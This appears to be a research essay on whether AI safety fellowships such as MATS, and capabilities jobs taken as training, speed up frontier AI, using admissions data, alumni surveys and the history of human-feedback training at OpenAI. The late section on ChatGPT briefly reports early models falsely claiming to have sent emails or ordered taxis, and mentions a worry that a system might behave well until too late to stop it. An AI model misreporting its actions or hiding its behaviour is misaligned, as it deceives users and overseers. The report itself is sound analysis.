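An engineer who takes a capabilities job to prepare for safety work but never makes the move has helped build more capable AI without the promised benefit to safety. There don't seem to be any published figures on how many people move from capabilities jobs to safety jobs, or how long they take.

Studies of job changes in AI don't separate capabilities work from safety work. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) uses career histories to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, classing each job as related to AI or not. A capabilities researcher who joined another company's safety team would count as one AI worker changing employer, and a move between teams at the same company wouldn't appear. The data also end before the frontier labs' main period of growth. Fortune (2025) reported on a study by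 SignalFire, an investment firm, of engineers moving between labs, and said that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some of them. But an engineer who moves to Anthropic because she cares about safety may still work on making its models more capable.

The founding of Anthropic is the best-known case of people with safety concerns leaving a frontier lab together. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the founders left OpenAI after two to four years. They included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. As the argument hopes, the founders built up skills, left over their principles and gave safety research more weight in their new company, but they also created another frontier lab.

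80,000 Hours says dozens of current and former lab employees have used their position to influence AI. It names Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither moved from capabilities to safety. Leung came from OpenAI's governance team, and Kokotajlo was a policy researcher there before he founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the dangers of rapid AI progress. A list of successes would also be a poor guide to the odds of making the move, because it leaves out people who meant to move and stayed. Estimating those odds would require following everyone who took a capabilities job with this plan and counting how many carried it out.

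Even Expert 1, who favoured such jobs, warned that it is comfortable to stay in a capabilities role, "continually getting promoted", and never quite reach the most important safety work. Expert 1 suggested that newcomers ask about jobs on the lab's safety team before accepting a pure capabilities role, and try to steer whatever job they get towards safety projects.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of a capabilities job depends on later moving to safety work. Suppose an engineer could start safety work now and do one unit of it a year for ten years. If she first spends three years on capabilities and this doubles her later output, she would do 14 units in the remaining seven years, provided she moves to safety. Her expected output is above ten units only if the chance that she moves is above about 71%, and that ignores any harm done in the first three years. If the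 training raises her output by only half, she would do 10.5 units, and the chance would have to be above about 95%.

The capabilities job looks worse on the short timelines that Todd discussed with Qureshi. If the engineer has only five useful years rather than ten, starting safety work now produces five units, while three years of capabilities work followed by two years of safety work at double output produces four. She would therefore do less safety work by taking the lab job, even if she were certain to switch afterwards. The job looks better for someone who can't get a safety job yet, because she gives up less safety work by waiting. But she should compare it with other ways to train, some of which would also prepare her for safety work and do less to speed up AI.

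## How fellowships recruit, train and place researchers

An engineer who wants to learn safety research without doing capabilities work can apply for a fellowship such as MATS, which began as a side project of Stanford students. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for the first full-scale cohort, including at least one mentor who worked at OpenAI. In *Summer 2026*, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It is now moving to three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

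### From application to offer

An applicant for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 first submits written answers and the names of two referees, and takes a 20-minute reasoning test. If she advances and wants to do empirical research, meaning experiments on AI models, MATS tests her technical skill and research judgement, partly through a coding task that takes three to five hours. She then applies to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and ranks her preferred ones. The mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set trial tasks, and rank the applicants. MATS combines the two sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer.

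MATS's page for its tenth cohort, which ran in summer 2026, doesn't give the number of applications. An unsigned review of that cohort's admissions, apparently written to help MATS plan the next one, reports about 2,200 applications and about 120 offers. The number of offers matches MATS's own count of fellows. The number of applications is plausible given the previous summer's figures. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in a discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that MATS had accepted 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows for that cohort, which implies about 2,300 applicants. However, Kidd also wrote that applications were growing 1.8-fold each year, which would imply far more than 2,200 in 2026. These figures put the acceptance rate at roughly one in twenty in both years.

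According to the review, MATS used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short and to grade the others against written criteria. For empirical research, half of the score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. MATS cut the research score by up to 40% for people whose experience had little to do with the streams they wanted, so someone with 80 out of 100 on everything could end up with 64. About 600 people went on to the mentors.

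The score that decided which applicants reached the mentors mostly measured ability, and none of its three parts covered concern about catastrophic risk. Applicants described their motivation at the start, though, and a mentor could turn down someone who seemed not to care.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host concluded that in practice applicants also need some finished research.

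### From mentor to job

Fellows work full time and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. One large group of mentors, which MATS calls the "megastream", shares a single application. Anthropic opens that stream with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects they want to supervise. Fellows try out some of the projects for about a week, then work with whoever pitched the one they end up on. They often get money and mentoring to finish it afterwards, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. According to MATS, people in this stream often go on to long-term safety research at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI.

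A lab researcher can watch a fellow work for months before the lab decides whether to hire her. Fellows can also apply to extend their research by 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed, so this trial period can last more than a year. By the end, fellows have a mentor who can recommend them to colleagues, and often a paper that other employers can read.

In a 2025 survey, 123 MATS alumni reported how the fellowship had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The review of MATS's admissions concludes that contacts and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if the last three answers are added together. The respondents chose to take part and probably did better than the average fellow.

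A fellowship is more likely to speed up AI development if it teaches new research skills, because the labs then have one more able person to choose from. A better résumé may only affect which of two equally able applicants gets a lab job.

### Courses, bootcamps and part-time research

Other programmes ask for less time or less experience. BlueDot Impact runs online courses that introduce people to AI risks and the field of AI safety. ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches the machine learning engineering needed for safety research, so its participants mostly practise known methods. SPAR pairs people with mentors for remote research projects that can fit around a job or a degree. Kidd said that a recent SPAR round had accepted about 300 people, three times as many as MATS, and that growth is easier for a remote programme that pays no stipend. He would bet that SPAR participants' research has significantly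 less impact on average than that of MATS participants, though he added that the comparison might be unfair.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the *Astra Fellowship*, which is much closer to MATS. The fellowship lasts three to six months and offers mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with help finding a job afterwards.

People often pass through several of these programmes. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, started in a student group at Harvard, attended a bootcamp on interpretability and applied for an internship at Redwood before he applied to labs. He told Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving that students in the group had kept pressing him to apply for things, and that this had made a real difference (*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 2026).

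In 2023, Bergal's team also asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, about the main influences on their careers. Some were lab employees. A quarter listed a university group among their top four influences and a fifth listed 80,000 Hours, but only six people listed MATS. The survey mostly covers influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was tiny, and the funder was asking about programmes it paid for. Even so, the answers suggest that many people choose the field well before they apply for a fellowship. For them, the fellowship affects how soon they get a job and with whom more than whether they work on AI.

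### Fellowships run by the labs

A lab that runs its own fellowship can train possible recruits and try them out directly. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its four-month fellowship since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full time on AI safety. That would be about 70 people if the share held for all 200, but some of them may still be in the programme. In an advertisement for new fellows, Anthropic says that 25–50% of fellows received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort, and that suitable applicants would be interested in a permanent job with the company. Applicants need strong Python skills but no doctorate or experience of machine learning.

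The fellowship began with safety research, and Anthropic has since extended it to other teams. In the same advertisement, Anthropic recruits "Reinforcement Learning Fellows", who may build training tasks related to safety or tasks that make its model Claude more capable in a field they know well. Another branch covers the performance of machine learning systems. Anthropic calls some of the projects "capabilities-focused" and takes applications for them through the same portal as those for safety projects, although it says it is working to separate the two. By default it considers each applicant for every branch. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) still listed the reinforcement learning and performance branches for January 2027.

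Someone who knows the programme as a safety fellowship could therefore end up on a capabilities project, though they can state a preference. The 35% figure covers only fellows whom Anthropic hired for safety work, so any it hired for capabilities work would be additional.

OpenAI started its own safety fellowship in September 2026. It runs until February 2027, so there is no hiring record yet. Fellows can work at Constellation, which also recruits for Anthropic's fellowship and hosts Anthropic's safety fellows in Berkeley.

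### The "mass movement building" objection

A widely read 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because fast growth would lower the quality of the field. Critics of the training programmes also complained that the programmes bring people into machine learning who would otherwise have done something else, and that some of them then do capabilities work.

In the discussion of Kidd's essay, a former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, gave an example from workshops the recruiter had helped at between 2018 and 2020, which introduced computer scientists to AI risk. The participant the recruiter most clearly influenced arrived with little interest in safety and left planning to work on it. A few months later, this participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still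 doing it at the time of the discussion. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

Kidd answered the complaint for MATS in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). He wrote that the typical fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have gone into AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly where people worried about AI risk would see it, such as LessWrong and the 80,000 Hours job board. It also made itself unattractive to others by paying much less than an industry internship and requiring applicants to know as much about AI safety as someone who had taken an introductory course. Kidd thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and that if it did, the safety researchers would far outweigh them.

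Commenters objected that MATS was worrying too much, since everyone already knew that AI was a good field for money and status. Kidd agreed that MATS was very unlikely to add to the hype, and said this was a large part of why it had begun advertising more widely. But he still wanted to select for concern about risk, because mentoring by lab scientists would also attract people who just wanted a career in AI.

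Kidd's argument about what fellows would otherwise have done is a strong answer to the charge that MATS swells the field of machine learning, but a weaker one to the charge that matters most for acceleration, that MATS supplies frontier labs. He wrote that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation". If a doctoral student would have spent her career on image generation and the fellowship leads her to a team that trains frontier models, she has sped up the most dangerous kind of AI, even though she would have worked in machine learning anyway. Kidd's reply therefore depends mainly on whether MATS picks people who will stay in safety work.

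### What has changed since 2023

MATS no longer requires applicants to know about AI safety in advance. Its winter 2027 stipend is $19,200 plus free housing and meals, which may still be low enough to put off people who mainly want money. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or $46,200 over twelve weeks, so low pay no longer discourages applicants to the field's programmes in general.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and, by Kidd's figure, 4.3% in 2025. Kidd said coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thought the fellows had become worse in the respect he cared about. He claimed that at the end of the programme half of them could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He blamed the demand for machine learning skill, because the employers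 with the most money want it and their jobs attract the most applicants.

Kidd called the claim about half the fellows incorrect but accepted much of the explanation. He said that more and more mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research, which he considers a good thing. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts had met fellows in the eighth who seemed never to have thought much about extinction, but believed that most were very concerned. So there is some evidence that selection for concern has weakened, but it comes from a few people's impressions, and better coding scores don't show whether it has.

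Kidd has also come to worry more about growing too slowly. In his 2025 essay he complained that funders had sometimes deliberately held back new organisations while the frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold each year. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. By his estimate, the number of trained researchers who reach safety work was growing only 25% a year, which would make it about six times larger in eight years. He said he didn't really understand the fear of dilution, because programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. Habryka replied that rejected applicants don't just go away, and that people who want the money and status learn to look like the candidates selectors want.

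The main funder has moved in the same direction as Kidd. Bergal's team, which funds training programmes, university groups and similar work, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She thinks many recent hires at safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding programmes that bring in others. She accepts that this kind of work can do harm, such as by giving influence to people who make the field worse, but she doesn't discuss fellows who move into capabilities work.

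### Habryka's test

Habryka thinks some of these programmes are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. In an online discussion of whether they had done more harm than good, he argued that anyone who blames them for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic must also credit them with making the danger widely known. Roughly, he said, the bad ones mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while the good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and to be accurate about it. He warned that no short description could capture his whole judgement.

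By this test, a fellowship in which people build tasks to make Claude more capable is bad, and one that sends people to an independent institute that publishes honest tests of AI models is probably good. MATS sends fellows both to labs and to independent organisations, so its rating would depend on the share who go to each. The hardest case is a fellow who joins a lab's safety team. Kidd would call her placement a success, because he estimates that very few alumni do capabilities work at labs, and she is doing the research he trained her for. Habryka would look at who pays her, what her shares are worth and whether her promotion depends on saying that the company's models are safe.

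## Where the alumni work

Applying Habryka's test to MATS requires knowing how many of its fellows joined frontier labs and what they do there, but nobody has published a reliable count. MATS has surveyed its alumni, an outsider has looked up several hundred fellows from MATS and similar programmes, and someone at MATS has quoted a ratio from records that MATS hasn't released. Depending on the source, estimates of the share of MATS alumni who do capabilities work range from 1% to 10%.

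### The 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS asked the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their careers, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About 35 (49%) had jobs or internships in alignment or in control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they don't share their makers' aims. Another 21 or so (29%) did alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) worked on capabilities. The remaining 15 were doing other things, such as a university research job on an unrelated subject.

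MATS originally published 7% for capabilities, counting five people. It later removed two who hadn't completed the programme before winter 2023–24 and so were outside the survey's scope. Two of the other three answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics, which left one person in 72. Including the two late answers gives 3 in 74, or 4.1%.

MATS called the 4.1% misrepresentative because it added only the late respondents who worked on capabilities, when several other alumni had also answered late. The objection is fair, but it doesn't bring the figure back to 1.4%. MATS didn't say how many others answered late. If ten did, the share would be 3 in 84, or 3.6%.

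MATS also published the three people's descriptions of their own work. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which carries out a model's first large training run. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked at a business incubator on start-ups meant to help AI safety, which isn't really what critics mean by capabilities work. MATS didn't say which of the three is the one left in the 1.4%.

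A reader asked whether the alignment category included safety staff at the labs. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd answered that they had generally chosen "alignment/control", and some had also chosen capabilities. The 49% therefore includes an unknown number of frontier lab employees. Respondents classified their own work, so someone whose safety research also makes models more useful would probably have ticked only the alignment box. Kidd added that MATS was separately looking up where each alumnus worked and would share the results.

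The larger problem is the 85 or so alumni who didn't reply. Those who went into safety work have more reason to answer a survey from a programme meant to produce safety researchers, and less need to explain their choice of work. If 10% of those who didn't reply were doing capabilities work, that would be eight or nine people. Adding the one respondent who was doing it gives a little over nine in 157, or about 6%. If 20% of them were, the overall figure would be between 11% and 12%.

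Weak evidence suggests that the people who didn't reply were more likely to work on capabilities than those who did. Survey researchers sometimes treat late replies as a clue to how non-respondents would have answered. Two of the late replies came from people in capabilities work, compared with one of the 72 that arrived on time.

### Fellows who hoped to join a lab

MATS also followed up a smaller group, whose outcomes suggest that it was hard to get into a lab at that time. Thirty-six fellows stayed on for a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. About five months later, 18 of them told MATS what they were doing. Six were independent researchers, four were working on doctorates and three had no job.

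Most of the fellows in the extension had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person in 18 did join a frontier lab, in a technical job unrelated to safety, though a single case is very weak evidence of how often this happens. MATS didn't say whether this person had wanted a safety job. If so, the case would fit critics' fear that the fellowships train more people for safety research than the labs' safety teams will hire, and that the labs have other jobs to offer the rest.

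Some independent researchers may also eventually take whatever AI job they can get, and a survey done within a year or two of the fellowship would miss the move. One respondent to the larger 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

### A file of 647 fellows

Christopher Clay looked up fellows himself rather than relying on them to reply. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes his dataset as the largest on alumni in the field. It covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. MATS has the most, with 218, followed by GovAI, which trains people to research AI policy, with 118. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

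Clay warned that he had produced his estimates quickly and called them directional. He used AI tools to extract information from people's profiles, then relied on his own judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who worked in AI safety. He found that the share of fellows who had stayed in AI safety was very similar to the roughly 80% MATS reported for its own alumni.

The 30 people may not all be capabilities researchers. Clay left out only those who were explicitly on safety teams, so the 30 could include someone who writes a lab's policy papers. This makes the 4.5% too high as an estimate of the share doing capabilities work. He also counted current fellows, who mostly haven't had time to take a job, which makes the figure too low as an estimate of the share of fellows who will end up in these jobs.

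The mix of programmes matters more, because about a third of the people in the file attended GovAI, Talos, IAPS or Tarbell, which prepare people for policy work or journalism rather than for training models. The share among MATS alumni could therefore be well above 4.5%. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would be nearly 14% of the MATS alumni in the file.

Clay could probably narrow this down from the data he already has. One reader asked him which labs the fellows worked for and how many worked on capabilities, and called this the biggest unanswered question. Clay offered to go back to it, but he doesn't seem to have published the breakdown. He shares the data only on request because it contains personal information.

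### Eight safety jobs for each capabilities job

The 1.4% figure came up again in 2026, in the discussion of Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A reader worried that such programmes lead people into capabilities work. Someone replied by citing the 2024 survey, which found 49% in alignment jobs and 1.4% in capabilities, and calculated that about three people went into capabilities for every 100 who went into safety.

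Another comment in the same discussion gave a much less favourable figure. According to its writer, career records that follow the same people over time showed eight MATS alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. The comment refers to "our alumni", so the writer was apparently Kidd, who became chief executive of MATS in 2026. MATS doesn't seem to have published the records, so outsiders can't check the ratio or see how MATS classified jobs.

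Still, the 8:1 ratio deserves more weight than most unpublished figures. The writer, who speaks for MATS, has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many of its alumni do capabilities work, and volunteered a ratio more than four times worse than the one a sympathetic reader had just taken from the survey.

A ratio of 8:1 means that of the alumni who work on either safety or capabilities, one in nine, or 11%, works on capabilities. The share of all alumni must be lower, because some do neither. When recruiting fellows for its ninth cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Later, when recruiting for summer 2026, it said that about 80% of alumni do. If the 8:1 ratio applies to the same people, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities and another 10% do something else.

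MATS counted 446 fellows to date when it advertised its summer 2026 fellowship. Ten per cent of them would be about 45 people, or five or six from each of its first eight cohorts. In 2023, Kidd thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers. Cohorts have grown since then, and the 80% and the 8:1 may come from different records, so the 45 is only a rough guess. But unless the 80% or the 8:1 is badly wrong, more fellows have gone into capabilities work than Kidd expected.

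If 80% of MATS alumni work on safety, at most 20% work on capabilities, so there are at least four people in safety for each one in capabilities. With the 75% that MATS now gives for alumni from before 2026, the minimum is three to one. These minimums count everyone who works on safety, including independent researchers and people in government, and they depend on MATS having classified people's jobs correctly.

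The 2024 survey and the 8:1 ratio could also both be accurate. The survey found 35 people in alignment jobs and one in capabilities. If people who didn't reply were just as likely to have alignment jobs as those who did, and 10% of them worked on capabilities, the totals would be about 76 in alignment and between nine and ten in capabilities, a ratio of about 8:1. The two figures would then differ only because of who answered the survey.

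### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. If it wrote to all of the roughly 450 fellows it counted by then, only about 27% answered. The review of MATS's admissions breaks down the replies of 106 people, from the fourth cohort onwards. By the review's figures, about 86 of them work at frontier labs, with the share ranging from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort.

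This can't be right. The same table lists about 101 of the 106 as working at AI safety organisations, so most respondents would have to work for both. People on a lab's safety team might reasonably choose both answers, but for this to explain the figures, nearly all the respondents would have to be on such teams, and MATS's own list of alumni employers also includes the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several nonprofits.

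The figures for the newest fellows are an even clearer sign of a mistake. The table lists 13 of the 15 fellows from the summer 2025 cohort and all 18 from its extension as already at frontier labs, though they would have answered while their fellowship was still running or had barely ended. Someone probably made an error when sorting the answers into categories. The review counts blank answers as "no", but that would make the figures too low, not too high.

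The column needs to be checked against the original answers before it is used. Even a corrected version would show only who employed the alumni, not whether they worked on safety or capabilities. Alumni also chose whether to reply, so the review treats the survey as an upper limit on how much good MATS does.

### The figures side by side

The table below puts the usable figures on the same two scales. The middle column shows capabilities workers as a share of everyone counted, and the right-hand column shows the same share after leaving out anyone who does neither kind of work.

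| Figures | Share of everyone | Share of those in safety or capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey as published | 1.4% (1 of 72) | 2.8% (1 of 36) |
| MATS, 2024 survey with two late answers | 4.1% (3 of 74) | 7.9% (3 of 38) |
| Clay's file, everyone at labs outside safety teams | about 4.5% (30 of 647) | about 5.5%, if 80% work in safety |
| The 8:1 ratio from 2026 | about 10%, if 80% work in safety | 11% |

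The 2024 survey rows include only people with jobs. Counting the independent researchers as safety workers would lower the right-hand figures to 1.8% and 5.1%.

The rows differ partly because different people did the classifying. In the survey, alumni chose their own category, and a safety researcher at a lab has good reason to choose alignment. Clay classified people by the team they worked on. MATS staff presumably did the classifying for the 8:1 ratio, but they haven't explained their rules, and the ratio could change a lot if they reclassified a few people who do both kinds of work. One of the three people in the 2024 survey had already described such a job, on alignment and pretraining.

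Time probably also explains some of it. The 2024 survey reached people about six months to two and a half years after their fellowship, when nearly a third of them were independent researchers. By 2026 they had had two more years to find jobs, and the labs had grown quickly. Newer cohorts might also differ, since MATS now puts more weight on the machine learning skills that labs want. The survey and the ratio cover different cohorts, so comparing them can't establish how much each change matters.

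The 1.4% figure is the least reliable of these estimates of how many fellows end up in capabilities work, though it is the most quoted. One more person in that category would have doubled it. For MATS alone, 4% to 10% fits the rest of the evidence better, and the upper end comes from the only source that claims to have followed people over time.

### Other programmes' figures

Other organisations publish less. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role or explanation of how BlueDot calculated the figure. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but the figure appears only in posts advertising the programme. Talos, which trains people for AI policy, gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. ARENA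 publishes reports that include the limitations of its data, and Thomas-Walters found its figures, like those of MATS, more modest.

None of these percentages separates frontier labs from other employers. Anthropic's figure for its own fellows, over 35%, covers a single lab but leaves out anyone hired for capabilities work. None of the figures shows how many people a programme sent into capabilities work.

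80,000 Hours has slightly better evidence about its headhunting service, which suggests candidates to employers. It says that in 15 cases an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. This is self-reported, but it bears directly on what would have happened without the introductions. The figure doesn't show how many of the 15 hires were at labs, or whether the employers would have found someone just as good.

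Adding up the totals from different programmes would count many people more than once. In Clay's file, 139 of the 647 people had attended at least one other fellowship, and 72 had gone on to another. Thirteen had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, the remote research programme, and seven between MATS and ARENA. If an engineer attends ARENA, then MATS, and then joins a lab, both programmes can count her as a success, and a critic who used their combined totals to estimate harm would count her twice.

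The number of fellows is growing. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If 4.5% of them, the share in Clay's file, took jobs outside safety teams at frontier labs, that would be about 90 to 110 people. The real number could be much lower, because many of these fellowships are part-time or take beginners, and some people will finish more than one. It could also be higher if the labs keep hiring at their recent pace.

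### What a comparison group would show

Even a perfect list of alumni and their jobs wouldn't show what effect the fellowships had. Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. None had compared its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

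She thinks MATS may be taking credit for outcomes that are due to its choice of applicants. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without any stipend, and people that keen might well have gone into alignment research anyway. But one respondent said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better.

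Her proposed remedy uses information the programmes already have. They score their applicants and reject most of them, so some narrowly get in and others narrowly miss out. These two groups should be about equally able, so if those who got in are much more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship probably made the difference. Researchers could look up most people's jobs online without another survey, though the programmes would need a proper legal basis for using the old applications.

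Thomas-Walters suggests counting safety jobs, but counting capabilities jobs in the same way would test the critics' claim. Suppose 10% of MATS fellows end up in capabilities work. If 10% of the applicants who narrowly missed out do too, MATS hasn't changed how many people do capabilities work. If only 4% of them do, MATS has added six capabilities workers for every 100 fellows. If 15% of them do, MATS has kept people out of capabilities work. This last result is plausible, since Kidd says that many rejected applicants are very proficient engineers or researchers, and some of them presumably take ordinary AI jobs.

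Comparing MATS applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off for reaching mentors would reveal little about the programme's effect, because mentors make the final choice and applicants who only just reached them had a poor chance of a place. It would be better to compare the fellows with the applicants mentors ranked just below them.

By the usual statistical formula, a study would also need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 10%. That is almost as many fellows as MATS had trained by the time it advertised its summer 2026 cohort, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes. There are enough applicants, though. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that their number rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth.

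Kidd replied that the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason anyone gets hired. He also objected to a reader's suggestion that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. He expects powerful AI within a few years and thinks every cohort counts, so he doesn't want to admit even slightly weaker fellows. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison Thomas-Walters proposes, which uses decisions MATS has already made.

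According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results. MATS is also working on its own new analysis. In *Impact Analyst*, a job advertisement for someone to collect data on fellows' careers, MATS admits that its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

MATS could answer some of these questions without a new study. The records behind the 8:1 ratio presumably include the employers that Kidd's team was looking up in 2024, and MATS could publish the number of alumni at each lab, by team, without naming anyone. If MATS has tracked people over time, its records should also show how many alumni moved from capabilities to safety jobs. The argument for taking a capabilities job to build skills lacks that figure.

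## Safety jobs that also speed up development

Even a complete list of MATS alumni by lab and team wouldn't show how many of them speed up AI, because people in safety jobs can do that too. It can happen in three ways:

1. A safety researcher gets a model to do what people ask more reliably. More people then pay for it, and the company spends the extra money on a more capable one.
2. A safety researcher discovers something about how models work or what they can do, and other researchers use the discovery to improve their own models.
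3. A company hires someone for safety work and later moves her to a product or a training run.

Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, thinks that successful safety methods generally make AI more useful. In *Paul Christiano* (2023), he told Dwarkesh Patel that getting a model to do what people want is part of what makes AI work as a technology, and that if companies were bad enough at it, they wouldn't build AI systems at all. Expert 8 in the survey by 80,000 Hours pointed out that a safety method can also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have thought too risky. But the extra income from these products speeds up AI only if it pays for work that wouldn't have happened anyway. If investors already give a lab as much money as it can spend on chips, a slightly better product does little to speed it up.

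A discovery speeds up other researchers because they don't have to find out for themselves what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs of models it released, and much of the rest went on experiments. A rival that learns which ideas work can skip many of those experiments. Smaller companies that copy the leaders can therefore be expected to spend a larger share on final runs. Of the two Chinese companies examined, MiniMax spent 22.6% on final runs, but Z.ai spent 12.3%, which was close to OpenAI's share, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

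Research on dangers can spread useful techniques too. Ellen warns in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that people at a lab who hear about a risky ability may be inspired to build it. Suppose someone testing whether a model could break into computer networks gets much better results by letting it keep notes and check its own work. That technique would also help the model with ordinary programming.

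Expert 3 would accept capabilities research only from teams that keep it strictly private. They complained that teams promising to become secretive later publish "a trail of breadcrumbs" in the meantime. Expert 6 was less worried about alignment projects that might also remove an obstacle to AGI. They advised researchers to discuss such a project with others first, but expected that most should go ahead, since a single project that isn't trying to advance AI will probably advance it little compared with the many that are. This is reasonable for the average project, but a few projects may cause most of the harm.

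There is little evidence that companies push safety staff into other work. Ellen points out that managers can order employees to do research they never signed up for and dismiss those who refuse. His only example is a third-hand rumour about Google DeepMind, which he says he can't confirm, and commenters in the job board dispute thought OpenAI had rarely done this. But safety staff can end up in product work without being ordered to, when their own project becomes a product.

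### How human feedback led to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-documented example of safety research that made AI more profitable. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He expected training on human judgements to cause problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted researchers to work on remedies, such as AI assistants that help the human judges. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in what might go wrong later. He hoped a working version would change their minds.

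Christiano considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. The first project went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then began using it in OpenAI's products, and their work grew into a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

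John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the later steps to Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024). OpenAI's basic language models continued whatever text a user typed, so they might follow a question with more questions. The company trained "instruction-following" models to answer the question instead. Schulman had also worked on a system that answered questions using web browsing, and he noticed that people always wanted to ask follow-ups. His team spent most of 2022 building a chat assistant on top of GPT-3.5.

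The chat format also improved the human feedback. People rating the older models had the vague task of judging whether one piece of text was a helpful continuation of another. They had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so the chat model learned more consistent behaviour. Some of the improvements made the model more honest as well as more useful. Early versions falsely claimed to have sent emails or ordered taxis, and Schulman recalled that about 30 examples were enough to correct this.

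OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS.

### What Christiano and his critics think it did

In an online essay in early 2023, Christiano defended his work by arguing that human feedback mattered little to the labs' income at that point. He said companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and that someone would have developed human feedback anyway once it became valuable. He also thought that holding it back would only have hidden how capable language models were, causing a bigger shock later. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

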